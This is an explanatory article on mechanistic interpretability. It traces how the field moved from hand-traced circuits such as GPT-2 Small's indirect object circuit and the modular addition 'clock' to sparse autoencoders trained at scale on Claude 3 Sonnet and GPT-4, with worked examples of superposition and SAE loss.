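# How the skills needed for mechanistic interpretability changed, from circuits in small models to dictionary learning at scale

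## What interpretability researchers study, and the tools they use

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A network learns by adjusting its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes down the procedure that results. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped it would explain known safety problems in language models and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

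Researchers disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, include any work that describes a model's internals. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each component does, and testing whether the description holds. What researchers need to know has changed in large part because the components are difficult to choose.

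### Inside a transformer

Most of this research is about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots. A transformer language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token.

The model starts by looking up a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, for each token. The list may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some details, one layer does this:

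h_new = h_old + a + f

Here h is the token's vector, a is the output of an attention layer and f is the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix and converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

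Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, takes a weighted average of what it reads from those tokens' residual streams, and adds the result to the stream of the current token. An MLP layer handles one token at a time. It expands the vector, typically to four times its length, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The resulting entries are the outputs of the layer's neurons. The layer then shrinks the vector back to its original length.

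An activation is the vector that a model computes at any one of these places for one token. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons have to pass information through it.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code" or "this token ends the phrase Eiffel Tower". In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda calls this "a fuzzy and non-rigorous idea" and explains it mostly by example. Researchers work from a more precise assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. This is plausible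 because a transformer mostly adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, which makes directions easy to write and read.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known small example uses two attention heads to continue repeated text. Given "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the surname is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the model should predict "urs". A head in an earlier layer adds to the residual stream at "urs" the information that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer attends to "urs" because it carries this information, and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. Researchers test explanations like this by intervening on the model, for instance with activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input to see whether the behaviour changes.

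### Why single neurons are hard to read

Early work on image models looked for features in individual neurons and found some that seemed to detect curves or dogs' heads. In language models, features were harder to match to single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across several neurons.

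Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to draw on paper. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the model has to keep track of three features: the text is Python code, a Bible verse or a news headline. (Let the neurons take negative values, which keeps the arithmetic short.) Three directions in a plane cannot all stand at right angles to each other. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

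code = (1, 0)  
verse = (−0.5, 0.87)  
headline = (−0.5, −0.87)

The model reads a feature back by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. When only code is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for code and −0.5 for each of the other two features. Because the false readings are negative, a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them, so the model has stored three features in two neurons without losing any information.

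| Text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings after ReLU (code, verse, headline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Verse | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Headline | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Code and verse | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When code and verse occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three features occur together, they cancel out completely. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. When Elhage and colleagues trained a two-dimensional model on five features that were always present, it represented only the two most important.

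Each column of the table shows what someone studying one neuron at a time would see. A value of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean a verse or a headline, and 0.87 on neuron 2 could mean a verse, or a verse with some code next to it. Neither neuron has a clear meaning, even though every feature does. With two neurons, a patient person could spot the triangle by eye, but a large model's layer has thousands of neurons, and nobody knows the directions in advance.

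Researchers disagree about whether large models really work like this. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, raised a stronger challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (autumn 2026). He had helped find the original example of superposition in an image model in 2019, and he now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. When he retrained the same model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on the threshold for what counts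 as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) found the Goodfire work well thought through but noted that nobody outside the large laboratories can tell whether it holds for models with unpublished architectures.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could have studied the neurons directly. From 2023, the field worked largely on the assumption that they couldn't, which is why the work came to require heavy engineering.

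### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning addresses the problem left at the end of the triangle example, where the directions are unknown. Given a large collection of activations, it looks for a list of directions, called the dictionary, such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. Without this limit, the problem couldn't be solved, because there are more unknown feature strengths than numbers to work them out from. Even with it, computers can't find an exact solution at any realistic size.

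Researchers settle for an approximation, the sparse autoencoder or SAE. It is a separate network with one wide hidden layer, and people train it on the activations of the model they want to study. It takes in an activation x and computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices, b_enc and b_dec are vectors of offsets, and training sets the values of all four. Each entry of f(x) gives the strength of one feature. The matching column of W_dec holds that feature's direction. The output x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

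loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the input. The sparsity penalty adds up the strengths of all active features, and the researcher picks λ to set how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used nearly this form and fixed every direction at length one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, let the lengths vary and multiplied each f_i in the penalty by the length of its direction. Without a rule like these, the SAE could lower its penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long, without becoming any sparser.

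We can work through the triangle example by hand, using its three directions as the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, with the offsets set to zero, λ = 0.1 and input x = (2, 0). The encoder's three products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, giving f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). The error is zero and the penalty is 0.1 × 2, so the loss is 0.2.

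Suppose the encoder had produced (3, 1, 1) instead. The decoder would compute 3 × (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) + (−0.5, −0.87), which is again (2, 0). Both answers rebuild the activation perfectly, so the error is the same for "code" as for "a lot of code, with a bit of verse and headline". The penalty makes "code" the better answer, because it adds only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the other.

The penalty also pushes feature strengths slightly too low during training, and a larger λ pushes them lower. If the encoder had given 1.95 for code, the squared error would be 0.0025 and the penalty 0.195, for a total of 0.1975, slightly lower than the total for the correct answer. Researchers have to choose a compromise value of λ, but the loss is not a reliable guide to whether the features make sense. Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for a single measure of whether an SAE was working,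 and found nothing satisfactory.

The features of a trained SAE have no labels, so Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was active and write a description. A language model then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description.

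Several common tools don't need a dictionary. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property they chose beforehand. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output matrix to an activation from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer, related tool, the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out a model's intermediate concepts. They released the code and a demonstration on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

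### The skills involved

Working out that three features belong on a triangle takes mathematical and conceptual analysis, as did the 2021 work on attention. Elhage and colleagues rewrote the standard equations to show that which token an attention head reads from is determined separately from what it copies. They admitted that their version would be "horribly inefficient" to run, but it is much easier to reason about.

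Experimental judgement is a different skill, and much of it is knowing which results to distrust. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that an automated tool had labelled with several unrelated functions. On inspection, the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. The tool missed this because it analysed only the preceding text.

Researchers also need to know how to train networks, which involves picking λ, the learning rate and the dictionary size, and noticing when a run has gone wrong. Bricken and colleagues found that some SAE units stopped activating partway through training. These dead features waste capacity, so the team periodically checked for them and reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

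Systems and data engineering includes running a model over billions of tokens, saving the activations, feeding them to the SAE fast enough, and splitting matrices too large for one chip. Engineering of this kind was part of the field before SAEs were. The author list of the 2021 attention paper marks core infrastructure contributors separately from core research contributors, and it marks Nelson Elhage as both.

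How much engineering a project needs depends on the size of the model, the dictionary and the stored data, which don't always grow together. Bricken and colleagues studied a tiny model with one layer and 512 neurons, but their largest dictionary had 131,072 features, or about 134 million weights in the encoder and decoder. They trained on 8 billion activations, which would fill roughly 8 terabytes at two bytes per number. Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked outside the large AI companies, studied a far bigger model, Pythia-410M, but one of their experiments used only about 7 million activations of 1,024 numbers each. At the same precision, those take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of 34 million features on a commercial model, but only for a single layer.

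In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues published circuits they had traced by hand in an image model. Researchers did similar work on very small transformers in 2021, and in 2022 they traced a circuit by hand in GPT-2 Small and built the toy models of superposition. SAEs worked on small language models in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic used transcoders, a relative of the SAE, to draw attribution graphs of how features influence each other inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. That December, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to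 18 months.

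## A circuit found by hand in GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and three colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. As far as they knew, nobody had made a larger attempt to reverse-engineer a behavior that a language model had learned from ordinary text.

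A person could do this task without understanding the sentence by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and saying the one that remains. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 Small does roughly the same. The model has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so they had 144 heads to search.

They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with 100 common first names and short lists of places and objects. Every filler word was a single token, which kept the positions in different sentences lined up. To measure performance, they used logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every token before converting them into probabilities:

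logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49% because many other words could also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which returned to the task with sparse features, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. That figure is comparable with the 99.3% only if both studies counted the same answers as correct.

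### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching needs a second sentence that lacks the information the model relies on. "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to" has the same grammar, but no name appears twice, so there is no single right answer. The researcher runs the model on this sentence and saves the output of one head. Then they run the model on the original sentence, replace that head's output with the saved one, and recompute everything after it. If the logit difference falls, the head contributed to the answer.

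This doesn't show how it contributed, since an early head may affect the model's output only through a later head. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which tests a single route from a sender head to a receiver, either the input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream.

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its output from the Alice sentence, and hold all other heads at their saved outputs from the original.
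3. During this run, record what the receiver would have taken in.
4. Run the original sentence one last time, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and compare the logit difference with the usual one.

Because step 2 freezes the other heads, the change can't reach the receiver through any of them. The team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

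To switch a head off completely, the researchers replaced its output with its average output over sentences with three different names. Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, possibly because later parts of the model depend on a head's usual output even when that output carries no information about the names.

### Working backwards from the answer

The finished circuit has 26 heads of seven types. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John.

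| Type of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass this information to the last word, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
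| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

The researchers found the heads in roughly the opposite order, starting at the output. Path patching showed that only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them raised the logit difference, and on average they directed 59% of their attention to the correct name. The researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever they attend to. To check, they passed the model's internal representation of a name straight through a head's output matrices and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

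Next they asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Path patching led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend mostly to the second "John". What these heads pass on was harder to establish. The message could amount to "avoid the name John" or "avoid the position where John first appeared", and in normal sentences both have the same effect. So the researchers wrote sentences in which the two clues disagree, and patched the four heads' outputs from these sentences into the original one. A simple formula fitted the results well:

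logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each clue counts as 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name clue counts as 0 if it refers to an unrelated name. With the right name but a reversed position, the formula gives −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher probability. Position mattered more than twice as much as the name. Patching software can't design an experiment like this one. Someone had to notice that both explanations fit the ordinary sentences, and then write new sentences to distinguish them.

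Two of the heads that supplied the position clue were induction heads, the kind that predicts "urs" after the second "Mr D". In this circuit, later heads instead used their output as a pointer to the first "John". A researcher who relied on the textbook description would have misunderstood their role.

The team discovered the backup heads when they switched off all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any single part. The behavior complicates every patching experiment, since removing one component can change what the others do.

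### How complete was the explanation?

The circuit contains 18% of the model's heads. Most of these heads matter at only one position in the sentence, so Wang and colleagues also counted pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit uses 1.1% of those pairs. They set three tests for the circuit.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the whole model's performance on the task. With every head outside the circuit switched off, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

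A circuit can pass this test and still leave out a lot. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them will still perform perfectly. To test for completeness, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both got worse by a similar amount. The two stayed close when the team removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one type. But when they searched for sets to remove, choosing one head at a time to make the gap as wide as possible, they found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several types, and the team couldn't identify what the circuit was missing.

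Minimality means that each head in the circuit is needed. For every head, the team found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. That threshold is low, and some of the backup heads barely met it.

They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit with 26 heads, so it would have seemed the better explanation on faithfulness alone. But even removing heads at random showed that it was incomplete.

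The circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, a second "Mary" should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

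The role of the MLP layers stayed largely unexplained. Switching off any one of them after the first layer did little harm, but switching off all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The team also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

### Trigonometry in the weights

Two months later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained a much smaller network much more fully in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They had trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 50 and 80, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17.

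The network solves this by placing the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 50 sits at 159.3 degrees and 80 at 254.9 degrees. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, and that is where 17 sits. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

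sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer gets the highest score, but on a single circle some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers lie 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart. On the first circle, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. On the second, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. When the network adds the scores from all five circles, only the right answer stands out.

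Tom Lieberum noticed that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves, and Neel Nanda worked out the algorithm from the weights. Anyone can see the waves in plots of the neurons, but finding the algorithm depended on mathematical skill. The researcher had to think of applying a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, and then recognise products of sines and cosines as parts of a trigonometric identity. Tests then gave convincing evidence for the algorithm. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its error by 70%.

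The result also explained a puzzling pattern in training called grokking. The network first memorised its examples, then suddenly began to answer new questions correctly after about 10,000 passes through the data. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could see the circular algorithm forming gradually, well before the test results improved.

They wrote that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measurements applied only to this task. Other networks trained to do the same addition may work differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work by Zhong and colleagues, who named this algorithm the "clock". Zhong and colleagues found that some networks learn a different algorithm, the "pizza", and that a network can contain several algorithms at once.

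### Who did this work, and what beginners had to learn

All five researchers on the GPT-2 study listed Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, as their affiliation, and one also worked at the University of California, Berkeley. Three of the five researchers on the addition study, including Nanda and Lieberum, were independent. But when Nanda appeared on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in early 2023, the host Daniel Filan said he had worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic before becoming independent and would soon join DeepMind. In the addition paper, Nanda wrote that the project would never have happened without the mentorship he received at Anthropic.

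The work needed only modest hardware. Wang and colleagues don't specify what they used, but GPT-2 Small's weights take up less than half a gigabyte at four bytes per number. A free notebook on Google Colab, which runs Python code on Google's computers, could handle models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium. Nanda and colleagues released their code as a Colab notebook.

Beginners' guides from this period were encouraging. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith wrote that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". The mathematics they listed is mostly linear algebra, especially what a basis is and why a matrix is a map between vector spaces. They also included basic probability and enough calculus to understand the chain rule. For programming, they listed Python, the numerical library NumPy and the machine learning library PyTorch,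 along with einops and einsum, two tools that help prevent mistakes when multiplying large arrays. They thought the main difference from ordinary machine learning was that researchers must understand every part of a transformer. As an exercise, they suggested completing a template notebook to build a working copy of GPT-2, with automatic tests to check the code.

Nanda and Smith advised people who had covered these basics to start doing research before learning more. The usual advice was to spend at least a third of one's study time writing code and to expect simple experiments to take minutes. Beginners also heard that models too big for a single graphics processor (GPU) weren't worth the trouble, and that running a model on more than 100 million tokens would take a lot of computing power. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, 80 times that number. The prerequisites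 guide doesn't cover splitting a model across several chips or storing large amounts of data.

### Seventy billion parameters

Researchers had also begun to study large models by hand before SAEs came into wide use. Nanda told AXRP that he and his colleagues at Anthropic had found induction heads in every transformer they checked, up to about 13 billion parameters. In July 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues published *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, an analysis of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total, about 36 times as many as GPT-2 Small.

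The team studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They looked only at how it finds the letter that matches its answer and left aside how it retrieves the facts. Smaller versions of the model can't match answers to letters. On a standard exam with four options per question, the version with 7 billion parameters picked the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the largest version got 68%.

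Because the residual stream is a running total, the researchers could calculate every component's direct effect on the logits without running the model separately for each one. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the positive effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the six exam topics they had chosen.

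Understanding the components was harder. The most interesting group, which Lieberum and colleagues called correct letter heads, attends to the letter of the right answer and copies it to the output. The team showed that three dimensions were enough to describe how these heads choose a letter, and that the four letters form a tetrahedron in that space. They guessed that the dimensions stood for "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. If so, the same description should work with other labels.

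Changing the punctuation made no difference, which was consistent with the researchers' guess. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. Part of what the heads use is therefore specific to the letters A to D. The researchers also tried to write the heads' behaviour as a short computer program, but found that variable names such as "item number" made the concept seem tidier than it was in the model. They described some of their results as noisy and at times contradictory. They also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched individually.

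The study required software engineering that the GPT-2 paper hardly mentions. Two team members had written the first version of the code for small models, and a third, János Kramár, extensively redesigned it to run on large ones. The authors also thanked two colleagues for help connecting to DeepMind's models and for accepting the changes that interpretability research needed. All seven authors worked at Google DeepMind, which had not released Chinchilla's weights, so an outsider with the same mathematical skills couldn't have done the study.

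### Automating the search

Lieberum and colleagues described the manual work as very labour-intensive and called for more automation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) had automated part of it a few months earlier. Conmy, who had worked on the GPT-2 circuit, and his co-authors observed that most such studies followed the same routine. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success. They then choose which components to treat as units, such as heads or neurons, and run a long series of patching experiments to remove everything that doesn't matter.

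Their algorithm, ACDC (short for Automatic Circuit Discovery), takes over the patching. It treats the model as a network of components joined by connections, or edges, and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the information passing through with the information from a prompt where the behaviour doesn't occur. It removes the edge for good if

D(full model, circuit without the edge) − D(full model, circuit with the edge) < τ

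D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC did well on a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already analysed by hand, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit they had found. On the sentences about Mary and John, it returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. That run took 8 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU, although runs that kept many more edges could take several hours.

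The nine heads didn't include the negative name movers. ACDC found them with a lower threshold, but also kept several heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported. Conmy and colleagues counted these as errors, but warned that the human-identified circuits they compared against probably contained mistakes too. Results also depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it replaced them with activations from other inputs. On language tasks, using zeros often gave worse results.

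The published circuit has since become a doubtful test for interpretability agents, because a model that has learned about it from training data can describe it without being able to find a new circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic.

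ACDC saved researchers the most repetitive work, but they still had to choose the behaviour, write the prompts and work out what each surviving component did. They also had to choose which parts of the model to treat as single units. Lieberum and colleagues had treated each MLP layer in Chinchilla as one unit and found that most of the 13 important layers strongly favoured one or two letters. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, so they learned little about how the layer worked. They suspected, because of superposition, that the right unit was a group of neurons, but they had no method for finding the groups.

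## Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Three months after the Chinchilla study, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for finding such groups of neurons, which involved training SAEs on a tiny one-layer transformer. By June 2024, Anthropic had also trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI had trained them on GPT-4. The equations of the SAE hardly changed between these projects, but training the SAEs and interpreting the results took more work.

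### Features in a one-layer model

The Anthropic team first trained the small transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then ran it over 40 million passages and kept the activation vectors for 250 tokens from each, 10 billion in total. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely, and repeated the work on a second transformer that differed only in its random seed.

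One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Even the neuron that matches the feature best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The second transformer has a very similar feature, and the two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91.

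One broad feature can become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, a pattern the researchers called feature splitting. For example, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing any kind of data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded other strings on which the feature was active and found ordinary text characters.

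To see how much the features left out, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The dictionary with 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and the largest preserved up to 94.5%. They warned against taking these numbers at face value, because they could reach similar percentages by training a new transformer with a much smaller MLP layer.

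### From 4,096 features to 34 million

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected to find abstract concepts there, and the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer has neurons, so the SAEs took less compute to train.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
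| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The team counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. For all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and also in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. To test whether the feature influenced Sonnet's behaviour, the researchers split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value and added the error back, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

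Features also kept splitting as the dictionaries grew. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The largest dictionary was still far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary with N living features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in every N tokens, or slightly less often. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion living features. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training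 Sonnet had.

### Choosing how to spend the computing power

The cost of training an SAE follows a rule of thumb that researchers also use for language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Compute here means the number of additions and multiplications. An SAE with F features, trained on vectors of length D, has about 2 × F × D parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Training on one token takes six matrix multiplications, two to run the encoder and decoder and four to work out how to adjust the weights and offsets. Each takes F × D multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is about 12 × F × D operations, or six per parameter.

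For the largest dictionary on the one-layer model, this comes to about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's residual stream. If it is 8,192, an SAE with 34 million features would have about 550 billion parameters. Training it on 40 billion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20,000 times as many as for the one-layer model's dictionary.

A run of that size takes too much compute to repeat until it works, so Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues looked for scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a training run and its result. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* (April 2024), they trained many SAEs on a four-layer transformer, varying the numbers of features and training steps, and noted which combination gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. Templeton and colleagues did the same for Sonnet and found that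 the lowest loss and the best numbers of features and steps all followed approximate power laws. Power laws appear as straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, so the team could extend the lines to larger budgets. As the budget grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The best learning rate fell, also following a power law, which the team used to pick a narrow range of rates to try in the large runs.

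The compute needed to train a larger dictionary depends on how much extra data each new feature requires. Templeton and colleagues suggested that an SAE might need a fixed number of examples of each concept. If so, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features, and a dictionary 32 times as large would need 32 times the data and 1,024 times the compute. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured slower growth in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before an SAE stopped improving rose with the number of features to the power of 0.65, so the same increase in dictionary size would take about 300 times the compute. They pointed out that this trend can't continue forever, because each feature would eventually have almost no data to learn from.

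A lower loss still didn't guarantee clearer features. When the Anthropic team tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, their measurements improved but the features became harder to interpret, and the team didn't know why.

### The April 2024 recipe

Conerly, Templeton and colleagues published their training settings in *Update on how we train SAEs*, a month before the Sonnet results. They considered the most important change since 2023 to be the new sparsity penalty, which takes the length of each feature's direction into account. The other main settings were these:

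| Choice | Setting | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the data | Average vector length of √n, for vectors of n numbers | Makes λ mean the same thing for every model |
| Starting weights | Random decoder directions, with the encoder as their transpose | Makes each feature start by reading the direction that it writes |
| Sparsity penalty | λ rises from 0 to 5 over the first 5% of training | Gives features time to form before the penalty can suppress them |
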